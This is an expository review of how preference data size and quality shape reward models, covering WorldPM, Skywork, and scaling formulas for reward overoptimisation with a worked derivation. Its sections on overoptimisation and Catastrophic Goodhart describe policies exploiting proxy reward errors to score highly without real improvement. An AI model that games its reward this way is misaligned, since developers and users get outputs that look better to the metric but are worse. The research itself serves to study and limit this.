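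The undated critique *Open-Data Reward Model Evaluations are Dead* raises the related suspicion that the Skywork team had learned which public data does well on benchmarks and then selected more of it. The first version of the team's earlier dataset overlapped with RewardBench, and the team removed the overlapping samples in a second version. Liu and colleagues removed pairs that shared 13 consecutive words with a benchmark prompt, but such a filter misses pairs that resemble the test without copying it. Their own comparison with human judgements is some evidence against the suspicion. On preference pairs that the team had kept for internal use, the 8B model agreed with those judgements 81.2% of the time, compared with 74.3% for GPT-4o.

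### Fifteen million forum votes

To choose a data source before scaling up, the WorldPM team trained a 7B model on 800,000 pairs from each of three sites and scored it on RewardBench. The model scored 84.4 with pairs from StackExchange, a group of question-and-answer forums, compared with 77.0 for Reddit and 69.0 for Quora. Pairs from the mathematics forum alone gave 83.3, which means that much of what the model learned from the votes was not tied to one subject.

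The researchers then collected every usable pair from StackExchange. Each pair consists of a question and two answers with different net vote counts, and the answer with more votes counts as preferred. They trained Qwen 2.5 models with 1.5B, 7B and 72B parameters for one pass over the data and measured the Bradley–Terry loss on 12 outside test sets during training. The results depended on what the tests measured.

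The loss followed a power law for all three model sizes on three tests with planted flaws, such as a false fact inserted into a good answer or a polished answer to the wrong question. This means that each doubling of the data cuts the loss by the same percentage, so each further improvement of the same size takes more data than the last.

Six objective tests covered programming, mathematics, science and instruction following, with answers that could be checked. The 1.5B model didn't improve on any of them. The 7B model improved slightly on two and got worse on some of the harder ones, including GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. Only the 72B model improved on all six. The small models learned little about correctness from more comparisons, probably because they could not determine which answer was right.

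On three tests of subjective preference, the loss soon levelled off or rose as the training data grew, whatever the size of the model. The labels came from HelpSteer2's trained annotators, GPT-4, and visitors to Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between two chatbots' answers.

### Why taste did not follow the same curve

Wang and colleagues suggest that forum voters and test annotators disagree about style. WorldPM relied less on length and formatting as training continued, whereas some annotators favor long, heavily formatted answers. A reward model could therefore improve in other respects and still score lower on the test.

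To check this, the researchers estimated how much length and formatting affected each set of labels and adjusted for it. The adjustment made a large difference for the Arena and GPT-4 labels, and afterwards the 72B model did better than the 7B model on the human-labelled sets. This supports part of their explanation, but the loss still didn't fall with more training data, which they call an open question. The HelpSteer2 labels are also a problem for the explanation, because style had little effect on them and yet the loss on them didn't fall either.

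The team also points to noise, since people disagree about what makes an answer useful. Noise limits how low the loss can go, so it could explain why the curve flattened, but it explains a rising loss less well. Score gaps that grew too large could cause a rise, because the Bradley–Terry loss heavily penalizes confident mistakes. However, the adjusted analysis rescaled the gaps to fit each test, and more data still brought no improvement.

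The results fit better with a systematic difference in what groups of people prefer, beyond length and formatting. StackExchange voters reward technical answers to technical questions, while Arena visitors ask for many other things. Skywork's comparison of 39 datasets shows how much it can help to train and test on votes from the same group. A reward model trained on about 100,000 Arena votes agreed with other Arena voters 69.4% of the time, the best result for any single dataset. Training on all the public datasets combined gave 65.5%. Overall, the Arena dataset was among the weaker ones, with an average of 61.7.

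Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, studied a subjective task using labels from a single model. They trained this 32B model on Reddit votes between short stories, then used it to label about 21,800 further pairs. They trained judges of 0.6B to 14B parameters on these labels and used the judges to train 4B story-writing models. Among judges that gave only a verdict, larger ones produced better writers, even when the judge was larger than the writer. The 32B model also rated the results, so the experiment shows that a larger judge can help on a subjective task, at least when training and testing follow the same preferences.

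Part of the problem may be that most reward models output only a single score. *Beyond Correctness* (2025) tested reward models on pairs of creative texts matched for objective quality. Models that output a single score, as WorldPM does, were right 52.7% of the time, and 27B versions did worse than 7B ones. Models that reasoned in writing before choosing reached 81.8%. No model could have predicted these preferences so well if they had been mostly noise.

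The WorldPM team also tested its models by using them to pick the best of 256 answers. An AI judge then compared the chosen answers with another model's. On the Alpaca Eval test, the 72B model did best after 600,000 training pairs. On Arena Hard, it kept improving until 10 million. The judge's instructions include a request for concise answers on Arena Hard but not on Alpaca Eval, which may partly explain why millions of extra pairs appeared to help on only one of the tests.

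### Comparing 7,000, 100,000 and 800,000 pairs

The WorldPM paper also compares three ordinary preference datasets of very different sizes: HelpSteer2, UltraFeedback and a mixture from the RLHFlow project. The team trained the same 7B model separately on each, without first training it on forum data. They adjusted the accuracies for length and formatting, but not the Arena Hard scores, which come from using each reward model to choose the best of 64 answers.

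| Test | HelpSteer2, about 7,000 pairs | UltraFeedback, about 100,000 | RLHFlow, about 800,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 57.7 | 59.2 | 65.4 |
| Mathematics | 70.7 | 72.1 | 76.6 |
| Agreement with Arena voters | 63.3 | 63.2 | 66.2 |
| Hard chat | 81.3 | 77.5 | 81.5 |
| Harmlessness | 72.7 | 69.7 | 62.9 |
| Arena Hard, best of 64 | 65.9 | 67.9 | 72.4 |

Results for code and mathematics improve from left to right in the table, while results for harmlessness get worse. These changes can't be attributed to size alone, because the prompts, the responses and what counts as a harmless answer also differ between columns. Trained annotators rated the HelpSteer2 answers, GPT-4 rated those in UltraFeedback, and the RLHFlow mixture combines material from several sources. A test of size alone would compare random samples of 7,000 and 100,000 pairs from the largest dataset.

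The fall in harmlessness also depends on the adjustment. Without it, the three scores are 68.4, 69.2 and 66.8, a much smaller fall. The 72B model shows a similar pattern, with scores of 69.0, 68.6 and 63.7 without the adjustment and 69.4, 69.6 and 60.5 with it. The largest dataset did worst every time, so the weakness is probably real, but its size is uncertain.

Skywork's trials also suggest that the source of the data is to blame. A reward model trained on the harmlessness part of HH-RLHF agreed with Arena voters on only 41.9% of pairs, which is worse than guessing. Annotators who reward refusals and evasive answers can train a model to prefer the opposite of what Arena voters want, and more of the same labels would only strengthen that preference.

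Forum votes were more useful as a first stage of training than as the only training data. The team repeated the comparison with 7B models that had first been trained on the 15 million StackExchange pairs. With HelpSteer2, mathematics rose from 70.7 to 76.0, nearly the level that RLHFlow's 800,000 pairs reached without the forum data. Code rose from 57.7 to 61.0, still well below RLHFlow's 65.4. The gains were mostly smaller for the larger datasets. With RLHFlow, code rose by 2.4 points and agreement with Arena voters by 0.6. Developers with few labels of their own therefore have the most to gain from training on forum votes first.

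Alibaba also tested forum training in its own pipeline. It trained one 32B chatbot with a 72B reward model that had forum training and another with a 72B reward model that did not. The first chatbot scored 64.5 on the company's internal programming test, compared with 56.6 for the second, and 93.1 on Arena Hard, compared with 91.1. The difference on MT-Bench and Alpaca Eval was negligible.

The gains on objective tests may matter less than they seem to, since automatic checks can assess much of what those tests measure. Wang and colleagues note that developers need reward models most in subjective areas, where 15 million votes brought no steady improvement. They expect progress there to come more from better ways of collecting judgements than from extra data.

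### Why one raw collection scaled and the other did not

WorldPM improved when trained on 15 million unchecked votes, but Skywork's models did not improve when trained on 12 million unchecked pairs. Model size may explain some of the difference, since WorldPM's clearest gains on objective tests came from a 72B model and the largest Skywork-Reward-V2 model is 8B. The teams also measured progress differently. WorldPM used loss, which can fall while the number of correct choices stays the same, and Skywork reported accuracy.

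The source probably matters more. People wrote the StackExchange answers, moderators removed many poor ones, and every vote came from the same kind of community. Skywork's pool mixed dozens of collections with different labelling rules. An experiment in WorldPM supports this reading. It used an existing reward model to remove pairs that the model ranked differently from the voters. This raised the RewardBench score from 69.0 to 85.4 for Quora, but only from 84.4 to 84.9 for StackExchange. Choosing StackExchange was therefore already a large part of the curation.

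The two teams disagree about what such filtering achieves. Skywork treats a rejected label as a probable error. When its researchers had people check samples, they agreed with 86% of the labels that the two reward models had kept and with 92% of those the models had reversed. Wang and colleagues warn that such a filter passes the old model's preferences on to the new one. They trained reward models only on the rejected StackExchange pairs, and these models scored between 16% and 20% on RewardBench. Reversing the models' choices would give 80% to 84%, almost as good as training on the pairs that the filter had kept. The researchers conclude that the rejected votes reflect a consistent preference in the opposite direction.

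The same result also fits Skywork's view, because a mislabeled pair should become useful when its label is reversed. The Arena votes help decide between the two views. Reward models trained on the rejected pairs agreed with Arena voters only 37% to 38% of the time, so these StackExchange preferences conflict with ordinary chatbot users' choices as well as with AI-made benchmarks. A developer building a general chatbot has good reason to drop or reverse them, but if the tool is meant for StackExchange users, the filter would remove some of the preferences that matter most.

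Skywork's results also cast doubt on the idea that predictions of subjective preferences can't improve with scale. Its 8B model agreed with Arena voters 77.3% of the time, compared with 68.3% for WorldPM's best 72B model, before adjusting for style. But the public datasets that Skywork tested include two collections of Arena votes. If its training pool also contained them, part of the gain came from training on Arena voters' preferences rather than from the number of pairs.

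### Large datasets in 2026

To get more out of a large collection without checking every label, Driss, Frick and colleagues (2026) kept all of the roughly 155,000 Arena votes in their dataset but gave some more weight than others. Their method, described in *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources*, trains a reward model, measures its loss on a small, carefully labelled target set, and calculates how that loss would have changed if each training pair had counted slightly more or less. It then adjusts the weights and repeats.

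With 6,796 pairs from science, mathematics and programming as the target, weighting the comparisons cut the loss on unseen pairs of that kind by 15%, to 0.578. The loss without weights was therefore about 0.68, close to the 0.69 of a model that always gives both answers the same score. By this measure, a 0.5B model trained on the raw votes had learned almost nothing about technical correctness. The votes included useful comparisons, but the others hid their effect until they were weighted. A weighted mixture of human labels and labels from Google's Gemini 3 Flash also did better than human labels alone and better than a mixture in which every label counted equally.

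Other researchers avoid labels. Fan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Reward Modeling without Human Supervision*, cut mathematical web pages in two and trained a reward model to prefer the true second half to second halves from other passages. Scores rose steadily as the training text grew to the full 11 million tokens, a tiny amount by pretraining standards. On RewardBench 2, a harder successor to RewardBench, a 3B model gained up to 7.7 points overall, 16.1 in mathematics and 5.4 in safety. The best reward model of this kind scored 57.0, compared with 84.1 for Skywork's 8B model. However, the method was competitive with Skywork's models of similar size at choosing between solutions to mathematics problems. Comparisons made from raw text seem able to replace many labels in mathematics, but far fewer elsewhere.

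Dou and colleagues had already found regular gains from synthetic comparisons in 2025. POLAR's pretraining loss followed a power law in both model size and computation. That loss measures how well the model recognises texts from the same writer, so it doesn't show that predictions of human preferences improve along the same curve. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) fitted a formula to results from 600 to 300,000 comparisons, but another reward model supplied all the labels, so the data lacked the conflicting tastes that caused problems for WorldPM.

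*WildReward* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) drew its data from real users' conversations with chatbots. A language model inferred from each user's next message how satisfied the user was with the previous answer. Most messages gave no clear sign, but about 186,000 items were usable. The reward model's accuracy rose with the amount of data. The researchers also compared pairs of equal-sized datasets, one with ten times as many users as the other, and the dataset with more users produced the better reward model each time.

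Correcting a very small part of this dataset had a large effect. Users often complain when a chatbot refuses a dangerous request, and the team corrected 572 items, 0.3% of the total, in which such a complaint had counted against a justified refusal. With the correction, the 4B model chose the refusal in 90.4% of test pairs where refusing was right, compared with 28.5% without it. But on harmless requests, the share of pairs in which the model preferred the helpful answer fell from 97.0% to 72.0%.

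## Is there a law linking the number of comparisons to the result?

If correcting 572 items can change a reward model that much, the number of comparisons alone can't determine the result. A law could still hold when label quality is constant, and researchers have looked for one in experiments where a single large reward model supplies every label.

### The first formulas, from 2022

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, ran the first such experiment at OpenAI. They used InstructGPT's 6B reward model in place of human labellers and called its score the gold reward. In each of 100,000 pairs of responses, they marked the one with the higher gold reward as preferred. They kept 10% of the pairs for testing and used the rest to train smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. The score from one of these smaller models is the proxy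 reward. In ordinary training a developer sees only the proxy reward, but the researchers could measure both.

As they optimised a 1.2B policy harder against a proxy, the gold reward first rose and then fell, while the proxy reward went on rising. They called this overoptimisation. Two formulas described the gain in gold reward, with d for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy:

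best-of-N: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

α measures how much the policy gains at first, and β measures how quickly the proxy's errors reduce that gain. Under the best-of-N formula, the gold reward peaks at d = α/(2β) with a gain of α²/(4β), so halving β doubles the maximum gain. The researchers chose this formula from results up to N = 1,000, about 6 nats, and it then correctly predicted results up to N = 60,000, about 10 nats.

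The formulas describe averages over many prompts, and a single prompt may not follow them. One prompt was a riddle about what is full of holes but still holds water. Out of 10 answers, the one a 12M proxy scored highest was "A sponge", with a gold reward of 0.48. Out of 100, it was an answer about a tornado, which had almost four times the proxy reward of "A sponge" but a gold reward of −0.34. Out of 30,000, it was an answer describing a pothole, with a gold reward of 0.55.

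In Gao and colleagues' experiments, both constants for best-of-N, α and β, changed smoothly with the size of the proxy. They followed no comparably clean curve as the number of comparisons varied, although more data brought higher gold rewards and less overoptimisation. There seemed to be a threshold at about 2,000 comparisons, below which proxies of every size were barely better than guessing, which gives a loss of 0.693. One pass over 2,000 comparisons brought the loss to 0.686 and four passes to 0.684, whereas one pass over 8,000 different comparisons brought it to 0.655. Larger proxies didn't need far fewer comparisons to cross the threshold, though the researchers note that this contradicted other results inside OpenAI.

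In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found that the reinforcement learning formula also fits methods such as DPO, with GPT-4's verdicts in place of the gold reward. Dataset size still affected the result only through α and β, and the formula doesn't specify how.

### A joint limit from data and optimisation

In September 2026, Ali Aouad, Aymane El Gadarri and Vivek Farias of MIT proposed an explicit formula in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. If a developer has M comparisons and lets the policy move K nats from its starting point, the attainable gain in gold reward grows as

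√min(log M, K)

with natural logarithms. The smaller of the two quantities sets the limit. More comparisons don't help a policy that may hardly move, and moving further doesn't help a policy with too little data.

Their theory starts from a large pool of possible responses. Each response has a gold reward R, drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. A prompt makes each response in the pool a suitable answer with probability p. Annotators label M pairs, chosen without knowledge of the prompt or the rewards. The policy then sees the labels and the prompt and selects a suitable response. The starting policy knows nothing about the rewards, so it earns μ on average. The gain Δ is whatever the new policy earns above that, and it satisfies

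Δ ≤ σ · √(2 · min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

The proof has two parts, one for K and one for M. Both use the fact that, for a normally distributed reward R and any positive number t, the average of e^(t(R−μ)) is e^(t²σ²/2).

The limit from K takes three steps:

1. Write P for the new policy's distribution and Q for the starting policy's. For any quantity f, the average of f under P is at most KL(P‖Q) plus the logarithm of the average of e^f under Q. To see this, rewrite the average of e^f under Q as the average of e^f · Q/P under P. The logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithms (Jensen's inequality), and the average of f + log(Q/P) under P is the average of f minus the KL divergence.
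2. Let f = t(R − μ). Its average under the new policy is tΔ. The starting policy chooses blindly, so its reward is an ordinary draw from the normal distribution, and the logarithm of the average of e^f is t²σ²/2. Therefore tΔ ≤ K + t²σ²/2.
3. Divide by t to get Δ ≤ K/t + tσ²/2. This holds for every positive t, so choose the one that makes the right-hand side smallest, t = √(2K)/σ. Both terms then equal σ√(K/2), and their sum is σ√(2K).

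The limit is tight for best-of-16 sampling. The KL divergence is about 1.84 nats, so the limit is 1.92σ. A perfect reward model would pick the highest of 16 normal draws, which averages 1.77σ above the mean.

The limit from M takes four:

1. M pairs contain at most 2M different responses. Since rewards are independent, the labels reveal nothing about any other response, and selecting one of those gains nothing on average.
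2. At most 2pM of the compared responses suit the prompt, on average. Imagine a policy that knows their exact gold rewards and takes the best one, or gains zero if all are below μ. Call its gain Z. A policy that sees only labels can't do better on average, so Δ is at most the average of Z.
3. Since Z is either zero or one of the values R − μ, e^(tZ) is at most 1 plus the sum of e^(t(R−μ)) over those responses. Its average is therefore at most 1 + 2pM · e^(t²σ²/2), which is no more than (1 + 2pM) · e^(t²σ²/2).
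4. By Jensen's inequality, e^(tΔ) is at most the average of e^(tZ). Take logarithms and divide by t, and the result is Δ ≤ log(1 + 2pM)/t + tσ²/2. This is the earlier expression with log(1 + 2pM) in place of K, so its minimum is σ√(2 log(1 + 2pM)).

The slow growth comes from step 2. Even a policy with perfect knowledge of the dataset can only pick the best item in it, and the best of many normal draws improves very little when the number of draws doubles. The bound doesn't depend on label errors.

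A developer could come close to this limit in the same idealised setting by taking √(2M) responses and comparing every pair once. This needs no more than M comparisons and reveals the full ranking. The logarithm of √(2M) is half the logarithm of 2M, so for large budgets the gain from picking the best suitable response is within a factor of √2 of the limit. With noisy labels, ranking the responses by their share of wins works almost as well once M is large.

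### The test with a 70B gold model

The MIT researchers took gold rewards from Llama-3.3-Nemotron-70B-Reward. They collected 1,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, sampled 600 responses to each from a 4B chat model and formed 300 pairs per prompt. They enlarged the datasets by adding prompts with all their pairs, from 600 comparisons on two prompts to 300,000 on all 1,000. The proxy reward models had 0.6B, 1.7B or 4B parameters.

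To test the proxies, the researchers sampled 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts. They applied best-of-N for many values of N and recorded the highest average gain in gold reward across those values. They also tried exponential tilting, which reweights the sampled responses using the exact solution of the KL-penalised objective to imitate ideal reinforcement learning. In the noisy runs, they drew labels with Bradley–Terry probabilities, and 33.6% of the labels differed from the noise-free ones.

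The formula a + b√log M, fitted separately in each of ten settings, explained 95% to 99% of the variation in peak gains across ten models (R² from 0.947 to 0.992). The table compares this formula with three alternatives in four of the settings.

| Proxy | Labels | Method | R² for √log M | R² for log M | R² for √M | R² for M |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | noise-free | best-of-N | 0.992 | 0.990 | 0.803 | 0.571 |
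| 0.6B | noisy | best-of-N | 0.951 | 0.954 | 0.775 | 0.537 |
| 1.7B | noisy | best-of-N | 0.963 | 0.957 | 0.743 | 0.511 |
| 4B | noise-free | tilting | 0.970 | 0.963 | 0.721 | 0.476 |

These results rule out gains proportional to M or √M over this range, but they don't settle whether gains follow √log M or log M. In statistical tests, √log M fitted better for the two larger proxies with noise-free labels, but there was no significant difference for the 0.6B proxy. With noisy labels, log M fitted that proxy slightly better. The two curves are hard to separate because √log M is almost a straight line in log M between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. A straight line through its two ends differs from it by at most about 4% of the total rise.

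The choice between √log M and log M matters more outside the tested range. Increasing the data a hundredfold, from 300,000 to 30 million comparisons, would add 59% of the rise already observed if √log M is right, and 74% if log M is.

### What more comparisons are worth

The next table applies the √log M formula with p = 1. The costs are based on a price of 50 cents per comparison, which is within the range the Skywork team estimated for its annotators.

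| Comparisons | Cost | √log M | Limit relative to 10,000 comparisons | Rise in √log M from the last tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | $500 | 2.63 | 0.87 | – |
| 10,000 | $5,000 | 3.03 | 1.00 | 0.41 |
| 100,000 | $50,000 | 3.39 | 1.12 | 0.36 |
| 1,000,000 | $500,000 | 3.72 | 1.22 | 0.32 |
| 10,000,000 | $5,000,000 | 4.01 | 1.32 | 0.30 |

Going from 10,000 comparisons to a million costs another $495,000 and raises the limit by 22%. Doubling the limit would require log M to quadruple, which means raising M to the fourth power, so a developer with 10,000 comparisons would need 10^16.

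The 22% figure depends on two assumptions. One is that p = 1, meaning every compared response is relevant to every prompt. If only one in a hundred is relevant, log M becomes log(M/100), and the same hundredfold increase raises the limit by 41%. Nobody knows the value of p for a real dataset, and the researchers describe it as a stylised measure of how well data carries over between prompts.

The other assumption is that the gain is proportional to √log M, as in the theory. The researchers' fit includes the constant a, which shifts the whole curve up or down. If a proxy trained on 600 comparisons were useless, which is plausible given the threshold that Gao and colleagues found, the gain would be proportional to √log M − 2.53 and would more than double between 10,000 and a million comparisons. The differences in the last column are safer to use because the constant doesn't affect them. By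 that measure, going from 100,000 comparisons to a million takes ten times as many additional comparisons as going from 10,000 to 100,000 and adds about 10% less.

### How far to optimise

The formula also bears on how far to optimise the policy. Aouad and colleagues recommend increasing the budget K in step with log(pM), because a smaller budget wastes some of the data and a larger one risks overoptimisation. A hundred times more comparisons therefore justify raising K by at most log 100, or about 4.6 nats.

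This gives a rate of growth rather than a stopping point. With 10,000 comparisons and p = 1, the upper bound stops rising at a budget of about 10 nats, and the guaranteed gain stops rising at about 5. For best-of-N, those budgets correspond to N of roughly 50,000 and 400. In the experiment, the researchers found the best N by looking at the gold reward, which a developer can't do.

The advice is even harder to apply to reinforcement learning. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-N to reach the same gold reward, and they warn against comparing the two methods by KL. With about 65,000 comparisons and p = 1, the upper bound stops rising at 11.8 nats. Stiennon and colleagues' summarisation policies went beyond that KL divergence, yet their summaries were about as good as best-of-N summaries with the same average reward. Much of the KL divergence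 in reinforcement learning apparently comes from changes to the text that don't affect its quality.

### How much weight the formula can bear

In the theory, a comparison gives no information about responses outside the pair, but reward models are useful because they generalise to new responses. The 128 test prompts and their answers were new to the proxies, so the theory, taken literally, sets p at zero for them and predicts no gain. The proxies did produce gains. The proof therefore can't explain the measured curve, although it suggests a formula that the experiment shows to fit.

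The theory also assumes perfect use of the data. For best-of-16, the limit from M exceeds the limit from K once pM reaches 3, so about three relevant comparisons would be enough. Real reward models need thousands before they choose much better than chance. For developers who optimise only lightly, the reward model's accuracy matters much more than this limit.

Assuming normal distributions seems to be a smaller problem. The MIT researchers plotted the gold rewards for four prompts, and all four distributions had a longer tail of bad answers than a normal curve, but the formula still fitted well. Extreme scores could do more damage. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that if rewards are heavy-tailed, meaning that huge values are not very rare, a policy can reach any average reward while its KL divergence stays close to zero. Step 2 of the first derivation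 then fails because the average of e^(t(R−μ)) is infinite. If the proxy's errors are heavy-tailed and real quality is not, the policy can get enormous proxy rewards without being any better than before. Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models and found scores consistent with light tails, so this problem is probably uncommon in current reward models.

A bigger limitation is that the experiment measured the gain from adding prompts with 300 comparisons each. At that rate, 10,000 comparisons cover only about 33 prompts, whereas HelpSteer2 spreads a similar number over roughly 10,000 prompts. A dataset with one pair per prompt might reach a given gain with far fewer comparisons, and its curve might have a different shape.

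The added noise was also independent from pair to pair, unlike the shared errors of human annotators. No formula of this kind would predict WorldPM's results on subjective tests. The MIT researchers leave tests with human preferences and with trained policies to future work.

### Error shrinks faster than reward grows

In *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023) studied how accurately comparisons can determine the reward itself. They assume that the reward is a weighted sum of d known features of a response, such as the numbers in the last layer of the base model. Training then only has to find the d weights, and with n comparisons the error in them is at most of order √(d/n). By this rule, going from 10,000 comparisons to a million cuts the error by a factor of ten, which sounds like a much larger gain than a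 22% higher limit.

The bound measures errors only in the directions in which the compared responses differ. In the paper's example with four answers, two features matter. The first subtracts one point and the second adds 0.1.

| Answer | Has the first feature | Has the second feature | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | yes | −0.9 |
| B | yes | no | −1.0 |
| C | no | no | 0 |
| D | no | yes | 0.1 |

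Suppose annotators compare A with B a million times and B with C once. A and B both have the first feature, so the million comparisons measure only the second, and the single comparison with C is the only evidence about the first. Under the Bradley–Terry model, B wins that comparison by chance 27% of the time. When it does, the standard fit treats the first feature as an advantage although it is harmful, and a policy that follows the fit picks A or B instead of D and loses at least one point. The researchers proved that the average loss stays above 0.1 however many times annotators compare A with B.

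A more cautious method does succeed in this example. It scores each answer by the lowest reward compatible with the data, so it avoids answers that the data barely covers, and its loss shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. In general, the loss is at most of order √(d/n) times a factor that measures how well the comparisons cover the best policy's answers. No method can improve on that rate in the worst case. This result assumes fixed features. If training also changes the features, as it does in practice, the bound includes an error that remains however large n becomes.

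*Sharp Analysis for KL-Regularized Contextual Bandits and RLHF* (2024) proved that when the objective includes a KL penalty, halving the shortfall from the best policy takes about twice as many comparisons instead of four times as many. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) showed in *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* that, with this penalty, the standard fit works without the extra caution, as long as the data covers the best policy. The penalty limits how much more likely any response can become, so the policy can't put all its probability on a response that won one lucky comparison. For rewards between 0 and 1, that limit is a factor of e^(1/β). At the β of 0.05 that Stiennon and colleagues used, the limit is about 485 million, so the penalty gives meaningful protection only when it is much stronger.

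The theory of Zhu, Jordan and Jiao and the √log M formula are compatible because they measure different things under nearly opposite assumptions. The theory measures how far a policy falls short of the best one, assuming that each comparison provides information about all responses with the same features. The formula measures how far a policy can rise above its starting point, assuming that each comparison provides information only about the two responses compared. If a few features determined the reward, a modest dataset covering all of them would be enough to learn the reward of every possible response, and only K would limit the gain.

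A large drop in a reward model's error can coincide with a small rise in reward. Suppose gold rewards have a variance of 1 and the proxy adds an independent normal error with a variance of 1,000/n, where n is the number of comparisons. The identity that Gao and colleagues derive for such errors implies that best-of-N achieves a fraction 1/√(1 + 1,000/n) of the gain from perfect selection. This fraction is 71% with 1,000 comparisons, 95% with 10,000, and 99.95% with a million. Going from 10,000 comparisons to a million cuts the typical error from 0.32 to 0.03 but raises the gain by only 5%, because the responses selected with 10,000 were already nearly as good as the best available.

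This calculation assumes that the error shrinks evenly for every response. That assumption fails in the four-answer example, because the weight of the first feature depends on one comparison however large n is.

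## Why can reward models that fit the same comparisons still disagree?

In that example, the harmful feature at least had one comparison of its own. Many features of real answers have none, because they never change unless another feature changes too. Consider a reward model that looks at two properties of an answer, whether it is correct and whether it is long, and gives it the score

r = a · correct + b · long

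where each property counts as 1 if the answer has it and 0 if not. Suppose that every pair in the dataset sets a long correct answer against a short wrong one, and that labellers prefer the long correct answer 90% of the time. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a 90% win rate corresponds to a score difference of log(0.9/0.1) = 2.20. The scores of these two answers differ by a + b, so any reward model with a + b = 2.20 fits perfectly.

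| What the reward model rewards | a | b | Long correct | Short correct | Long wrong | Short wrong | Predicted chance that short correct beats long wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 2.20 | 0 | 2.20 | 2.20 | 0 | 0 | 90% |
| Both equally | 1.10 | 1.10 | 2.20 | 1.10 | 1.10 | 0 | 50% |
| Length | 0 | 2.20 | 2.20 | 0 | 2.20 | 0 | 10% |
| Length, with a penalty for correctness | −1.00 | 3.20 | 2.20 | −1.00 | 3.20 | 0 | 1.5% |

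All four reward models have the same training loss and pick the labellers' choice in 90% of new pairs of this kind. Another 100,000 such pairs would give a more precise estimate of the sum but no evidence for one row of the table over another. However, best-of-N with the last model would choose long wrong answers over long correct ones.

Data like this arise easily. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) describes annotators who prefer detailed answers because the terse ones leave out important qualifications. Ordinary pairs also differ in many other ways. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues, 2024) reports that only 18% of the distinct tokens in a pair of UltraFeedback answers appeared in both. The researchers instead had GPT-4 Turbo revise an answer as little as possible and marked the revision as preferred, which raised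 the overlap to 43%. Even so, the revision they print as an example is longer than the original, in addition to correcting a count of Paris restaurants from two to three.

Reward models can disagree because some features vary together in the dataset, or because the dataset lacks the relevant comparison. For example, it may have no pair that includes an answer in Finnish. The models can also disagree about quantities that no number of comparisons can reveal.

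### What fifty different pairs can settle

If we add fifty pairs that compare a short correct answer with a long wrong one, and the short correct answer wins 80% of them, then a − b = log(0.8/0.2) = 1.39. Combining this with a + b = 2.20 gives a = 1.79 and b = 0.41, so labellers care about correctness more than four times as much as about length.

The standard error of a log-odds estimate from n pairs with win rate p is 1/√(np(1 − p)), which for the fifty new pairs is 1/√(50 × 0.8 × 0.2), or about 0.35. If the dataset has 10,000 pairs of the original kind, the standard error of a + b is only 0.03. Nearly all the uncertainty about a and b therefore comes from the fifty new pairs, and each has a standard error of about 0.18. The 95% interval for b runs from about 0.06 to 0.75, so labellers probably like length, but it is unclear how much. Adding 100,000 pairs of the original kind would leave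 the standard error of b at 0.18 to two decimals, whereas adding another fifty of the new kind would reduce it to 0.13.

This solution assumes that length adds the same reward to right and wrong answers. If length instead added 0.81 to a correct answer and nothing to a wrong one, and correctness alone added 1.39, both win rates would be unchanged. Ruling this out requires comparing a long correct answer with a short correct one.

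Zhu and colleagues, whose theory of feature weights gave the √(d/n) rule, also give the condition under which comparisons determine the scores of responses that share no features. Each response can be drawn as a point, with a line between each pair that labellers compare. If the lines connect all the points, enough labels determine every score up to a common shift. If the points form separate groups, the labels don't determine how one group ranks against another. In the example, long correct and short wrong responses form one group, and short correct and long wrong responses form the other. We can compare the two groups only by assuming that length always adds the same amount to the score. A dataset such as HelpSteer2, with two responses per prompt, consists almost entirely of separate groups, so a reward model can learn about new answers from it only through features that answers share.

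### How training makes the choice

A training run still ends with definite values of a and b. With only the original pairs, each step of gradient descent changes a and b by the same amount, because both features always differ together. The sum a + b moves towards 2.20, while a − b keeps its starting value. If the starting weights are random, the random seed determines whether the model rewards correctness or length.

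The base model also affects which features a reward model relies on. Suppose the base model represents length with a value of 2 and correctness with a value of 1. Starting from zero, training then raises the weight on length twice as fast, and each unit of that weight adds twice as much to the score. Length ends up contributing 1.76 of the 2.20 points and correctness 0.44. Real training also changes the features, so this arithmetic is only a rough guide. But it suggests a reward model will rely most on whichever explanation its base model represents most strongly, even if the labellers had another in mind.

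### What no comparison can reveal

Comparisons don't fix the overall level of each prompt's scores, so they don't show whether any of the answers is good. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) notes that knowing the reward of one reference answer is enough to make the best-fitting reward unique. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues give an example in which the winning answer deserves 8 out of 10 and the losing one 6. A chatbot that usually earns 9 would get worse by learning to imitate the winners. They estimate that about 80% of the winning answers in UltraFeedback came from models weaker than the one they were training.

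Comparisons can leave more undetermined in a more flexible reward model. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) gives each answer an average quality and a spread, which represents disagreement among people. Doubling every average and spread leaves every predicted win rate the same. Asking people whether individual answers meet two fixed standards resolves this ambiguity. Suppose quality follows a normal distribution, 84% of people say an answer meets a standard set at 0, and 16% say it meets one set at 1. The average must then be one spread above 0 and one spread below 1, so both the average and the spread are 0.5.

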